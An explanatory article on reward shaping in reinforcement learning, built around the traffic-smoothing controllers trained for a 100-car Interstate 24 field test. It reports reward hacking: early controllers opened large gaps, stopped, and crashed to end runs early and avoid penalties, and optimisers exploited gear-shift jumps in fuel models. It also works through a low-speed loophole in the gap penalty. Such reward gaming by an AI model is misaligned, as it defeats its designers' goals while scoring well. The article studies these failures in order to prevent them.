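# How reward shaping in reinforcement learning produces unintended behaviour: large gaps in traffic control and related cases

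## Reward shaping and the basics of traffic flow

Reward shaping means adding hand-designed rewards to a reinforcement learning task whose real goal gives feedback too rarely. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most numerical reward, so it can learn behaviour that nobody intended if a reward is badly chosen.

In the central case, researchers preparing a 100-car field test on Interstate 24 near Nashville trained a controller to cut the fuel consumption of the traffic around it. A car can burn very little fuel by standing still and drive very smoothly by staying far behind the vehicle ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) call stopping the "degenerate" solution, meaning that it maximises the reward as written but defeats its purpose. They penalised large gaps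 to discourage the controller from adopting it.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step of a reinforcement learning task, the environment is in some *state*, and the agent takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. On a highway, the full state would include the position and speed of every vehicle, but an agent usually observes only part of it. Jang and colleagues designed one controller that mainly observed its vehicle's speed, the speed of the vehicle directly ahead (the leader) and the distance between the two, along with target speeds from a central traffic server. Its action was an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared.

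The rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes is its *policy*, in this case a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over one run of the task (an episode), with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Most tasks involve chance, so the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

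The discount factor, γ, strongly affects an agent's behaviour because it sets how much later rewards count. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a task with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent earns more by arriving sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As a rough guide, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second corresponds to two seconds. That is too short for smoothing traffic, because fuel saved a minute later, after 600 steps, would count for practically nothing. With γ = 0.999, the same saving would keep a little over half its value.

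### Why designers add rewards

The most direct way to reward fuel economy would be to give the agent a single reward at the end of the drive, based on how far all the vehicles had travelled per gallon. Jang and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because a reward that is zero at every step but the last is very hard to optimise. A controller that chooses an acceleration ten times a second makes 3,000 choices in five minutes, and one number at the end gives almost no indication of which choices helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and traffic makes it worse because disturbances move slowly along a road. Kreidieh, in a sidebar to the same article, notes that a controlled car's action may take hundreds of steps to have a meaningful effect on the reward.

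Other tasks are difficult because the agent never reaches the goal while it is still acting more or less at random. Every attempt then earns the same return, so the returns don't show which actions are better.

Intermediate rewards give an agent feedback sooner. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, use the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The environment gives a reward of −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise, so an untrained agent gets no useful feedback until the pole falls. They add a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent pushes in the direction that corrects the pole's lean, which gives it useful feedback within a single step.

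Designers need to choose the size of these extra rewards carefully. Ten corrective pushes earn as much reward as one fall takes away, before discounting. This does no harm in the cart task, because the pushes that earn the extra reward also keep the pole up. In few tasks does the extra reward match the goal so closely. Hu and colleagues give the example of the video game Doom, where a designer has to assign values to picking up objects, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. No rule gives the right values, and designers will probably have to try many versions before an agent plays well.

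### Three practices under one name

People use "reward shaping" loosely for at least three things, and they go wrong in different ways.

A *proxy reward* stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers want to achieve whether or not any reward expresses it. For example, designers can measure the fuel burned at each step and reward reductions in it, hoping to improve fuel economy over whole journeys. A proxy fails when a policy scores well on it but badly on the true objective, which is called reward hacking. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find such a policy.

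Another kind of addition is a *penalty* for something the reward left out. Passengers want to arrive and other drivers object to an enormous empty space in front of a slow car, but a fuel measurement captures neither, so the designers penalize the agent for large gaps. The trouble usually lies in the size of the penalty and the point at which it starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent does best to accept it and carry on as before, while a penalty that is too large outweighs the original goal. If it applies only beyond some threshold, the agent can leave any gap up to that threshold without penalty.

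Strictly speaking, a *shaping reward* only helps the agent learn a task that another reward already specifies. Hu and colleagues write the total reward on which the agent trains as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. The designers do not care about F for its own sake, so a policy that collects a lot of F while neglecting r is a failure. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a small extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again indefinitely instead of trying to win. Adding an arbitrary bonus may change which policies are best. Potential-based shaping prevents this by restricting F to a particular mathematical form.

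This last failure is easy to miss early in training, when a designer sees only faster learning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can ever reach. They recommend writing down the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each, which would expose the loss.

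The recommendation is harder to follow in driving than in football because driving has no predefined true reward. Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary between true reward and shaping reward then becomes unclear. Even a single term can belong to both. For example, Jang and colleagues penalise hard acceleration partly for comfort, which is therefore one of their aims, and partly as a further proxy for energy use.

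### Bad rewards and stalled training

A trained agent may behave badly because the written reward ranks a bad policy highest, or because training stopped at a poor policy when a better one would have earned a higher return. The agent's behaviour can look the same in both cases, and an invented example shows how to tell them apart.

Suppose that a parked car burns 0.1 litres of fuel in an episode and a well-driven car burns 0.5. If fuel is the only term in the reward, parking scores −0.1 and driving scores −0.5. The car parks, and further training will not get it moving, because parking is the better policy under that reward. Adding a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the road raises the score for driving to 0.5 and leaves parking at −0.1. If the trained car still parks, the problem is in the training, not the reward. Perhaps its early attempts at driving used fuel without reaching the end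 of the road, so parking scored better than anything else it had tried.

The second kind of failure is common and has a standard explanation. Jang and colleagues trained their controllers with a policy gradient method, which changes the policy step by step in the direction that seems to raise the return. Murphy notes that, for many common classes of policy, such methods provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, though a very different one may score far higher.

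Designers can check a reward by taking a policy that people agree is good, computing its return under the written reward, and comparing that with the return of the trained policy. If the good policy scores lower, the designers have to change the reward, because even a perfect optimiser is, as Knox and colleagues put it, "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". If the good policy scores higher, the remedy is better exploration, a different algorithm or a shaping reward. Shaping is therefore a way to help stalled training, but if done carelessly it can turn a sound reward into a bad one.

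### Gaps, throughput and waves

Traffic engineers measure following distance in two ways. The *space gap* is the distance in metres from the front bumper of one vehicle to the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. The *time gap*, which many papers call time headway, is the space gap divided by the following vehicle's speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) with a space gap of 30 metres has a time gap of one second. At 10 metres per second, the same space gap gives a time gap of three seconds, and for a stationary car the time gap has no finite value. A rule set in metres can therefore require quite different behaviour from a rule set in seconds when traffic is slow.

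*Throughput* is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. Long gaps tend to reduce it. If cars five metres long travel at a steady 30 metres per second with 30-metre gaps between them, about 3,090 pass each hour in a single lane. If every car doubles its gap to 60 metres, only about 1,660 pass. The loss is smaller when fewer cars leave longer gaps, so it depends heavily on the *penetration rate*, the share of vehicles that the learned controller drives. In one set of simulations, Jang and colleagues placed 19 simulated human drivers behind each controlled car, a penetration rate of 5%. If only that one car in twenty doubles its gap, throughput in the steady example drops by about 4%. Real congestion is not steady, and smoother traffic may offset some of the loss. Still, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory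 Data* (2024) reports simulations in which a larger permitted gap saved more energy and usually came with lower throughput.

The reason to accept any loss is the *stop-and-go wave*, a slowdown that travels backwards through dense traffic, often without a visible cause. When one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and the next brakes harder still, until cars further back stop. They then have to accelerate again, which uses more fuel than driving steadily.

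Jang and colleagues recount an experiment by Stern and others in which 21 people drove around a circular track. Traffic waves formed although the track had no junctions or bottlenecks. The experimenters then switched one car to a hand-written control rule named FollowerStopper, which holds a chosen speed unless safety requires a lower one. The variation in speed fell by 50 to 80% and fuel consumption by 20 to 40%. This is a large effect for a single car with no learning involved, but a ring favours it because no vehicle can enter or leave and every car is directly or indirectly following the controlled one.

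### How a gap absorbs a wave

A controlled car is following another car, both travelling at 20 metres per second. The leader instantly slows to 10 metres per second, stays at that speed for five seconds and then instantly returns to 20. It therefore covers 50 metres less than it would have without slowing. Real cars take time to change speed, which alters the numbers but not the principle.

If the second car starts 20 metres behind the leader, it will hit the leader after two seconds unless it brakes. It has to slow about as much as the leader does, and so does the car behind it. If it starts 70 metres behind, it can hold 20 metres per second throughout. The gap shrinks to 20 metres, which is still a time gap of one second, and the drivers further back don't have to slow down. If it starts 45 metres behind, it can slow to 15 metres per second instead of 10 and end up with the same 20-metre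 gap, so the slowdown it passes back is half as deep.

After using its spare distance to absorb a slowdown, the car must rebuild that distance before it can absorb another. It is now 20 metres behind its leader, and could recover its 50 metres of reserve by driving at 19 metres per second for 50 seconds while the leader drives at 20. A controller that smooths traffic must therefore let gaps open and close as conditions change, and some large gaps are part of doing this well. In one simulation that Jang and colleagues describe, the lead vehicle stopped completely about 300 seconds into the run. The controlled cars behind it, which kept larger gaps than the simulated human drivers, slowed down but never stopped.

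### The Intelligent Driver Model

Those simulated humans follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers commonly use to represent human drivers. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its space gap to the car ahead and how fast it is closing that gap. On an open road, the simulated driver accelerates and then eases off as the car approaches a preferred speed. A braking term counteracts this acceleration. It is proportional to the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, so halving the actual gap makes the braking term four times as strong. The desired gap consists of a minimum distance for standing traffic, an allowance that grows with speed (in effect a preferred time gap), and an adjustment that lengthens the desired gap when the car is catching up with the one ahead.

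Jang and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that small disturbances grow as they pass from car to car, and they added random noise to each acceleration to start the waves. The model never produces a collision in continuous time, but the simulation runs in discrete steps and mixes different kinds of vehicle, so they also added safety rules.

The simulated drivers thus produce waves by design, so the fuel savings from smoothing them are only as realistic as the parameters behind the waves. The simulator that Jang and colleagues used for training also has a single lane, with the lead vehicle replaying speeds recorded on Interstate 24. Other cars cannot pull into the space that a controlled car leaves open, which removes one of the most obvious drawbacks of a large gap. Jang and colleagues therefore added a lane-changing model, based on recorded data, to check how the controllers performed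 when other vehicles cut in.

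## The fuel-saving highway reward that favours large gaps

The designers of the Interstate 24 controller wanted traffic to travel further on each gallon of fuel. Their reward instead measures the fuel that vehicles burn at each step, so parking scores well on that measure. Two of the reward's four terms are meant to prevent parking and very large gaps.

### From miles per gallon to fuel per second

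Fuel economy is distance divided by fuel, and nobody can compute it until a drive is over. Vinitsky (2022), in *From sim-to-real*, a doctoral thesis that includes earlier work on the same project, shows how to replace it with a reward at every step. If a car has to cover a road of fixed length L, and E is the fuel it burns at each step, its fuel economy is

L ÷ (E₀ + E₁ + E₂ + …)

L is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best fuel economy is the one that burns the least fuel in total. The designers can therefore give the agent a reward of −E at each step.

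The argument holds only if the car has to cover the road. Otherwise, the reward does not depend on distance, and the agent earns more by burning less fuel per second, however far the car travels.

Suppose, in round figures, that a car uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres when cruising at 30 metres per second and 1 litre per hour when idling. In 50 seconds, the cruising car travels 1.5 kilometres and burns 0.105 litres, while the idling car travels nowhere and burns 0.014 litres. Cruising is better by distance per litre, at about 14 kilometres against zero, but idling is more than seven times better by fuel burned. These rankings hold for any car that burns less fuel per second when idling than when cruising.

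The penalty on acceleration does not change this ranking. A car incurs it while braking to a stop but not while standing still. Keeping a very large gap also avoids most of the penalty.

Vinitsky encountered the problem in a simulation of about a mile of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles, where he trained cars to save fuel in stop-and-go traffic. He notes that the best policy under the reward −E is still to come to a full stop. Of the remedies he considered, a bonus of 2.5 for every 50 metres a car completed improved fuel efficiency most.

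A bonus of this kind rewards distance, and the designers have to set its size roughly right. In the example above, driving burns 0.091 litres more fuel than idling and covers 1.5 kilometres, so the bonus must equal at least 0.061 litres of fuel per kilometre. With a smaller bonus the car still maximises its reward by parking, and with a much larger one it does so by hurrying and wasting fuel. Vinitsky acknowledges that a reward with the bonus is no longer exactly equivalent to miles per gallon.

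Even an exact measure of miles per gallon would leave out travel time. For the midsize sedan in Vinitsky's simulation, the most economical speed was about 16.7 metres per second, or 60 kilometres per hour. This did no harm on his congested road, where traffic moved more slowly than that. On an open highway with traffic moving at 30 metres per second, a controller that maximised miles per gallon for that car would slow to little more than half the speed of the traffic and let the gap ahead grow. Some of the incentive to leave large gaps therefore comes from the fuel objective itself and would remain even if the designers could reward fuel economy directly.

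### Does the road have a fixed length?

Jang and colleagues justify the per-step fuel reward by saying that the simulation covers a fixed length of road, so rewarding lower fuel use in effect rewards fuel economy. Vinitsky makes the same argument but adds the condition that the vehicle must complete the whole trajectory before the episode ends.

The training runs did not meet that condition. Lichtlé and colleagues explain in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers*, a shorter paper on the same controller, that each run used a random 50-second piece of a recorded drive. The complete drives lasted between about 500 and 1,200 seconds. Each run ended after 50 seconds wherever the controlled car was, so the distance it covered could vary even though the lead vehicle's motion was fixed.

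The shortfall in distance is limited, however, because an override rule makes the car accelerate when the gap ahead becomes too large. A car travels as far as its leader minus any growth in the gap between them, so limiting the gap also limits the shortfall. The gap limit is 120 metres at speeds up to 20 metres per second and rises to 180 metres at 30 metres per second.

How much this helps depends on the speed of the traffic. If a car starts two seconds behind a leader travelling at 30 metres per second, its gap can grow from 60 to 180 metres, so it covers 120 metres less than the leader's 1,500, a shortfall of 8%. Behind a leader travelling at 10 metres per second, the gap can grow from 20 to 120 metres, and the shortfall is 100 metres out of 500, or 20%. Behind a leader travelling at 2 metres per second, a car that starts 20 metres back can stand still for the entire run without exceeding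 the limit.

The claim about a fixed length of road is therefore a fair approximation for long drives, because the same 100 metres is only 2% of the distance in a 500-second drive at 10 metres per second. It is a poor approximation for 50-second runs in slow traffic, where the stop-and-go waves are. Some of the fuel a car saves in such a run is fuel it would burn soon afterwards to catch up.

Vinitsky similarly warns that minimising fuel over his 100-second training runs for Interstate 24 may produce behaviour that is worse over a longer run. He kept the runs short because the estimates that guide policy gradient training become noisier as runs get longer.

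Lichtlé and colleagues supplied the cumulative miles and gallons during training, but only to a second network, which predicts future rewards to make learning more stable. This does not change the policy's reward. Their evaluation is less vulnerable to this problem than their training, because they ran the finished controllers on complete drives and divided total distance by total fuel. A controller that saved fuel merely by covering less ground would score little better on that measure.

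### The four terms and the override rules

The full reward at each step is

r = −0.06 × Ē − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × [h outside its limits] − 0.005 × (h ÷ v) × [h > 10 and v > 1]

Ē is the average fuel consumption rate of the controlled car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it, a is the controlled car's acceleration, h is its space gap in metres, and v is its speed in metres per second. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

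The reward increases when the drivers behind burn less fuel, which encourages the controlled car to smooth traffic. Lichtlé and colleagues chose the coefficients by grid search, training controllers with many combinations of values and comparing them. They repeated each experiment with four to eight random seeds because training sometimes got stuck in a local optimum.

The third term depends on two rules that override the policy's chosen acceleration. If the gap is too small, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If it is too large, the car accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. The braking rule takes priority, and a further rule keeps the speed between 0 and 35 metres per second.

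The lower limit comes from an estimate of the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. The car brakes when the estimate falls to six seconds. Using the cars' true speeds would be unsafe, because if both travel at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing and the rule would permit a gap of one metre. The designers therefore increase the controlled car's speed in the calculation by about 13% and add another metre per second. At 30 metres per second this gives 35, an apparent closing speed of 5, and a minimum gap of 30 metres. When both cars are stationary, the minimum is 6 metres.

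The upper limit is

maximum gap = max(120 metres, 6 seconds × speed)

At 10 metres per second, six seconds of travel is only 60 metres, so the limit is 120 metres, which is a time gap of 12 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the limit is 180 metres, a time gap of 6 seconds. Both articles describe the rule in words as applying when the space gap exceeds 120 metres or the time gap exceeds 6 seconds, but the formula is more permissive. It takes the larger of the two distances, so a car's gap must exceed both before the rule applies. For example, the rule does not apply to a car travelling at 10 metres per second that is 100 metres behind its leader, even though its time gap is 10 seconds.

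A car outside these limits loses 0.6 at every step. The paper does not state the unit of Ē, which is needed to compare this penalty with the fuel term, but gallons per hour would make the two terms similar in size. In that unit, the fuel term subtracts 0.12 per step for cruising in the earlier example and 0.016 for idling, so a group of cars that stopped would save about 0.10 per step. The penalty for an excessive gap is then about six times the saving, so a car that parked permanently while the leader drove away would lose reward. The override rule also prevents this by forcing the car to move again.

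Within the limits, the first three terms penalise a gap of 119 metres no more than a gap of 40. The fourth term therefore penalises the time gap, h ÷ v, so that the penalty rises with the gap well before the gap reaches the limit.

### How the time-gap penalty disappears at low speed

The cost per step of the time-gap term, calculated from the formula, is as follows.

| Speed (metres per second) | 40-metre gap | 60-metre gap | 100-metre gap |
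|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 1.1 | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At highway speeds the penalty for a large gap is small. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared incurs a penalty of 0.02 per step, which is more than the entire penalty for a 100-metre gap at 30 metres per second. A controller may well earn more reward by keeping such a gap if this avoids some hard braking. At low speeds the penalty for the same gap is larger, which discourages the car from crawling far behind its leader.

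The penalty then disappears when the car slows to 1 metre per second, presumably because the designers had to allow for stationary cars, which have no finite time gap. As a result, a car moving at 1.1 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres loses 0.455 per step, but can avoid the whole penalty by slowing to 1 metre per second. Neither article discusses this case, and the figures are calculated from the published formula, not observed in a trained controller.

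If the leader is again moving at 2 metres per second, a controlled car that follows 20 metres behind at the same speed has a time gap of 10 seconds and loses 0.05 per step. A car that stands still gets no time-gap penalty while its leader slowly pulls away. The follower can also avoid the penalty by staying within 10 metres of the leader, where the term does not apply, but it still burns more fuel than the stationary car.

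The other terms do little to close this loophole. The fuel term favours standing still, and so does the acceleration term once the car has stopped. The human drivers behind also have to stop, which temporarily reduces their fuel consumption. They all burn extra fuel when they set off again, but this does not count if it happens after the 50-second run ends. Only the upper gap limit discourages stopping. From a starting gap of 20 metres, it takes effect after 10 seconds if the leader moves at 10 metres per second, but only as the run ends if the leader moves at 2 metres per second.

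The loophole therefore exists only in very slow traffic, and the car has to move again once the gap reaches 120 metres. Some evidence also suggests that the trained controller did not use it. In the simulation where the lead vehicle stopped completely, the controlled cars behind slowed down without stopping.

The shape of the penalty may have helped keep the policy from learning to avoid it by stopping. With a gap of 60 metres, the penalty rises from 0.03 at 10 metres per second to 0.27 at 1.1 before it disappears. The return therefore gets worse as the car slows, and a training method that improves the policy in small steps may never reach the speeds where the penalty is gone. Dividing the gap by the speed or by 1, whichever is larger, would be a more reliable safeguard. A 60-metre gap would then carry a penalty of 0.3 at any speed below 1 metre per second, and cars queuing normally would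 still have no penalty because the term ignores gaps of 10 metres or less.

### Exploits in the fuel model

The fuel term depends on a model that estimates consumption from speed and acceleration, and a controller can exploit quirks in that model as well as the missing distance. Khoudari and Seibold describe an example in a sidebar to the article by Jang and colleagues. A detailed model of a particular car includes its gear shifts, so the estimated fuel rate jumps wherever the car changes gear, and an optimiser can settle on driving patterns that exploit those jumps.

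Suppose a car burns 1.0 millilitres of fuel per second at 18 metres per second, but 1.3 at both 20 and 22 because of the way its gears work. Holding a steady 20 metres per second burns 1.3 millilitres per second. Spending half the time at 18 and half at 22 gives the same average speed but burns an average of 1.15, before counting the fuel needed to change speed. If that extra fuel is small enough, surging and slowing uses less fuel in the model than driving steadily.

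This may be accurate for the one car, so the controller would not be exploiting an error. But the controller is meant to smooth traffic made up of many different cars, and Vinitsky points out that the speeds at which the jumps occur vary sharply from vehicle to vehicle. A pattern that suits one gearbox would make everyone behind vary their speed, and most would gain nothing from it.

The researchers replaced the detailed models with fitted polynomials that average out the jumps. Khoudari and Seibold designed the new models to have two properties. At any given speed, the fuel rate is a convex function of acceleration, so each additional bit of acceleration raises the fuel rate by more than the last. At any given acceleration, fuel per metre is a convex function of speed. Under reasonable constraints, these properties make a constant speed the most fuel-efficient way to drive, apart from a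 minor exception near the point where the engine cuts off its fuel supply.

The smoothed model removes the incentive to surge but not the incentive to stop, since a stationary car also holds a constant speed. The reward measures fuel burned per second, and a stationary car does well on that measure even though its fuel use per metre is unlimited, because it burns some fuel and covers no distance.

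The cars Vinitsky trained for Interstate 210 also accelerated gently almost all the time and relied on a separate safety rule to brake sharply at the last moment. In his fuel model, braking uses no fuel, and fuel use rises faster than acceleration. At some traffic speeds, the trained cars had better fuel economy than cars using FollowerStopper, the hand-written rule from the ring experiment, even though FollowerStopper was given the right speed in advance and used less acceleration overall.

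The reward had no term for comfort, so this was a sensible way to earn it, although it made the drive unpleasant. The later reward for Interstate 24 penalises the same behaviour. Braking at 3 metres per second squared reduces the reward by 0.18 per step through the acceleration term, and a car that waits for the override rule to brake loses another 0.6. Jang and colleagues say they penalised the overrides so that the policy would not rely on them.

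### What the trained controllers did

Lichtlé and colleagues say that the reward might encourage stopping and unreasonable gaps, but they do not report a controller that behaved in these ways. Jang and colleagues do report misbehaviour in early versions of the controller. They list five successive versions, with the behaviour that led them to change each one.

The reward for version 1 contained only the controlled car's own fuel consumption and squared acceleration. In simulation, the cars opened large gaps to do well on the energy model, and they crashed "in order to avoid penalties". They probably crashed because a collision ended the run. When every step has a negative reward, a car that crashes early receives fewer penalties. For example, with a reward of −0.1 per step, a complete run of 500 steps scores −50, and a crash after 20 steps scores −2.

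In version 2, the designers added 1 to the reward at every step, which makes it worthwhile to keep driving as long as the penalties at each step total less than 1. They also added a fixed penalty for gaps outside the limits. The simulated cars still crashed and left large gaps. The bonus cannot prevent this if the gap penalty is larger than 1, and the gap penalty was 2 in a similar reward that Vinitsky used.

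Most of the version 2 controllers also made fuel economy worse, and those that saved fuel for the controlled car did not save any for the traffic as a whole. Worse miles per gallon is what one would expect if the cars responded to a reward for burning less fuel by covering less distance. But failed training could also explain the result, and the published list does not give enough detail to tell which happened.

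Version 3 counted the fuel of the 24 vehicles behind as well, gave the controller a record of the leader's recent speeds and trained it over a longer horizon. Jang and colleagues report that this "eliminated simulated crashes and stopping behavior". The wording implies that earlier controllers had sometimes stopped, although the entries for versions 1 and 2 mention only crashes and large gaps. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to reporting a trained highway controller that parked to save fuel.

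But the large gaps remained in version 3. Fuel economy rose well above the level of the simulated human drivers, and the controller kept the maximum distance that the override rule allowed. This was probably the correct response to its reward, which did not yet penalise gaps within the limit. Lichtlé and colleagues also observed that a higher limit led to greater energy savings. The controller's observations included the exact limit.

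Version 4 added a small penalty that grew with the gap. The controller then kept "reasonable space gaps", and its fuel savings were no smaller than before. The penalty may still have reduced fuel savings, because version 4 also received target speeds from the central traffic server, which may have made up for any savings lost to the smaller gaps. The list of versions describes the penalty as proportional to the space gap, but the published formula uses the time gap. A penalty on the space gap would not have the loophole at low speed, because it doesn't depend on speed.

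A controller can also stay far behind the car ahead for reasons unrelated to how policies rank under its reward. Vinitsky describes a smaller test on Interstate 24 in August 2021, with four controlled cars in a group of eleven. Their reward penalised gaps above 120 metres, and the controller learned during training to stay below that distance. In a replay of one of the road tests, it kept a time gap of roughly three seconds.

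The controller had learned to avoid gaps above 120 metres, so it had little experience with them. At high speeds, when the car ahead was more than 150 metres away, it slowly decelerated, which widened the gap. Such gaps arise easily on a real road, for example when the car ahead changes lanes. The radar also gave a reading of 250 metres whenever it detected no vehicle, which sometimes happened on sharp curves.

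A stronger penalty would not have solved this problem, because the controller already avoided large gaps whenever it could. Vinitsky instead adjusted the trained controller's output, gradually replacing its chosen acceleration with a fixed 0.75 metres per second squared as the gap approached and passed 120 metres. The two values had equal weight at 120 metres, and the fixed value had a weight of 95% at 150 metres.

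In a separate task, Vinitsky's cars stopped because of a training failure, even though their reward favoured moving. He trained them to regulate the flow into a model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The best runs scored about 10, and cars that drove into the bottleneck without pausing scored a little over 8. Scores below 2 meant that the vehicles had mostly stopped completely. When the learned controllers drove 40% of the vehicles, the scores swung rapidly during training. Vinitsky attributes this to many agents learning at once, which keeps changing the conditions each one faces.

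Version 5, the controller that ran on 100 cars in November 2022, could not command a stop. It set the speed and following distance of each car's own adaptive cruise control, which continued to brake for the vehicle ahead. Its reward penalised the squared difference between the car's speed and the target speed from the server, instead of the time gap, so stopping incurred a large penalty whenever the target was well above zero. After drivers complained about comfort, the engineers also required the controller to request speeds of at least 20 miles per hour and no more than 15 miles per hour below the car's average speed over the previous second.

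## What larger gaps gained and cost in simulation and on Interstate 24

The Interstate 24 controllers smoothed traffic by keeping large gaps, so their designers could not treat every large gap as a fault. In one simulated drive, Jang and colleagues compared the first controlled car in a line with a simulated human driver in the same position, using the Intelligent Driver Model for the human. The human driver mostly kept the smallest gap that the override rule would have allowed, while the controlled car left larger gaps. The designers therefore had to decide how large a gap to accept for a given fuel saving.

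### How much gap a wave requires

In the earlier example, the leader lost 50 metres by slowing down, so a follower with 50 metres to spare could hold its speed. A follower with 100 metres to spare would have saved no more fuel and taken up more road. Larger waves need more room. If a leader stops for ten seconds instead of travelling at 20 metres per second, it loses 200 metres, but the override rule allows a gap of only 120 metres at that speed. A higher limit should help in traffic with many such stops, which fits Lichtlé and colleagues' finding that larger permitted gaps saved more energy.

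A small share of controlled cars can cause the loss of throughput that usually came with those savings. If cars are five metres long and every 25th car keeps a gap of 80 metres while the rest keep 30, steady throughput is about 5% lower than if they all keep 30.

### Results on six recorded drives

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the trained controller on six recorded drives not used in training. In each simulation, 200 vehicles followed a lead vehicle that replayed the recorded speeds. The controller drove either 4% of them (8 cars) or 10% (20 cars). The rest were simulated human drivers, and traffic waves grew among them only at speeds below 18 metres per second. The first drive was mostly free-flowing, and the other five mixed low and high speeds.

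The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all the vehicles together, compared with a run in which every vehicle behaved like a human driver.

| Recorded drive | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4% controlled, lane changes | 10% controlled, no lane changes | 10% controlled, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
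| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

The gains are largest on drive 6, which had many stop-and-go waves. They grow more slowly than the number of controlled cars. Without lane changes, increasing the number of controlled cars from 8 to 20 raises the gain on drive 6 from 20% to 29%. The first few cars do much of the smoothing, and Jang and colleagues observed that controlled cars further back in a line kept smaller gaps on average because the waves that reached them were weaker.

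With 4% of cars controlled and lane changes included, fuel economy on drive 6 rose by 15.4% and throughput fell by about 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues describe the fuel economy gain as a cut of over 15% in energy consumption. This slightly overstates the saving, because a 15.4% rise in miles per gallon means about 13% less fuel for the same distance.

The value of this exchange depends on how many people want to use the road. If the road has spare capacity, losing 5% of its capacity has little effect. If demand already exceeds capacity, the loss makes more drivers queue further back, and the simulation does not count the fuel they burn because it includes only the 200 vehicles. Stop-and-go waves form in dense traffic, so the controller saves the most fuel when the road is likely to have little spare capacity.

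Most of the benefit came from the car's own observations. On drive 6, at 4% and without lane changes, removing the central traffic server's target speeds reduced the gain from 20.0% to 16.9%.

### What single-lane training hides

On a real highway, unlike in the single-lane training simulator, other drivers can move into a large gap. Suppose a controlled car travels at 20 metres per second with a 70-metre gap ahead, and a five-metre car pulls into the middle of it. The controlled car now has a gap of 32.5 metres. If it needs 20 metres for safety, its reserve has dropped from 50 metres to 12.5. To rebuild that reserve, it has to drop back, which slows the drivers behind it, and another car may move into the new gap.

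Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes only when they evaluated the finished controller. At each time step in their model, another vehicle may cut in ahead of any vehicle, with a probability that depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the leader. The leader may also leave the lane, with a probability that depends on its speed. The researchers fitted both probabilities to data from Interstate 24. The model adds and removes vehicles in a single lane, so it leaves out any braking that a lane change causes in the neighbouring lane.

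Lane changes reduced the fuel gains on drives 3 to 6. The worst case was drive 5 at 4% penetration, where the gain fell from 17.1% to 8.4%. The gains rose on drives 1 and 2. The article does not explain why, but cut-ins may disturb traffic that would otherwise be fairly smooth, giving the controlled cars more to smooth out. The average gain across the six drives at 4% penetration fell from 11.1% to 9.2%.

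Throughput changed in the opposite direction. Among the runs with controlled cars, it was highest when lane changes were possible, because human drivers filled the gaps. Cut-ins recover some of the lost road space, but they also use up the controlled car's reserve distance. This controller trained without cut-ins; one that encountered them during training might learn to leave gaps that fewer drivers enter.

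### When fuel economy and throughput both improve

A large gap reduces throughput little when traffic ahead is queuing for a bottleneck, as long as cars keep reaching the bottleneck fast enough to use its full capacity. In a sidebar to the article by Jang and colleagues, Lichtlé describes a simulation of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles with a speed limit of 5 metres per second at the far end. Controlling 10% of the cars reduced average fuel consumption by 25% without reducing throughput.

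The Interstate 24 experiment was also meant to raise throughput at bottlenecks. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a project page about the system that set the target speeds, lists this goal alongside saving fuel.

Before the field test, Jang and colleagues compared candidate controllers in three simulated conditions: a bottleneck, a travelling wave and free-flowing traffic. The controllers drove 4% of the vehicles. The candidates included a low-speed policy and a high-speed policy, which the designers combined for the field test. The table shows changes relative to traffic with only simulated human drivers, for the first of two versions of the speed planner.

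| Condition | Policy | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed | −6.7% | +14.7% | +8.7% |
| Bottleneck | High-speed | −0.9% | +13.2% | +3.2% |
| Bottleneck | Combined | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Wave | Low-speed | −18.5% | +2.0% | −1.7% |
| Wave | High-speed | +1.4% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Wave | Combined | −17.5% | +1.7% | −2.1% |
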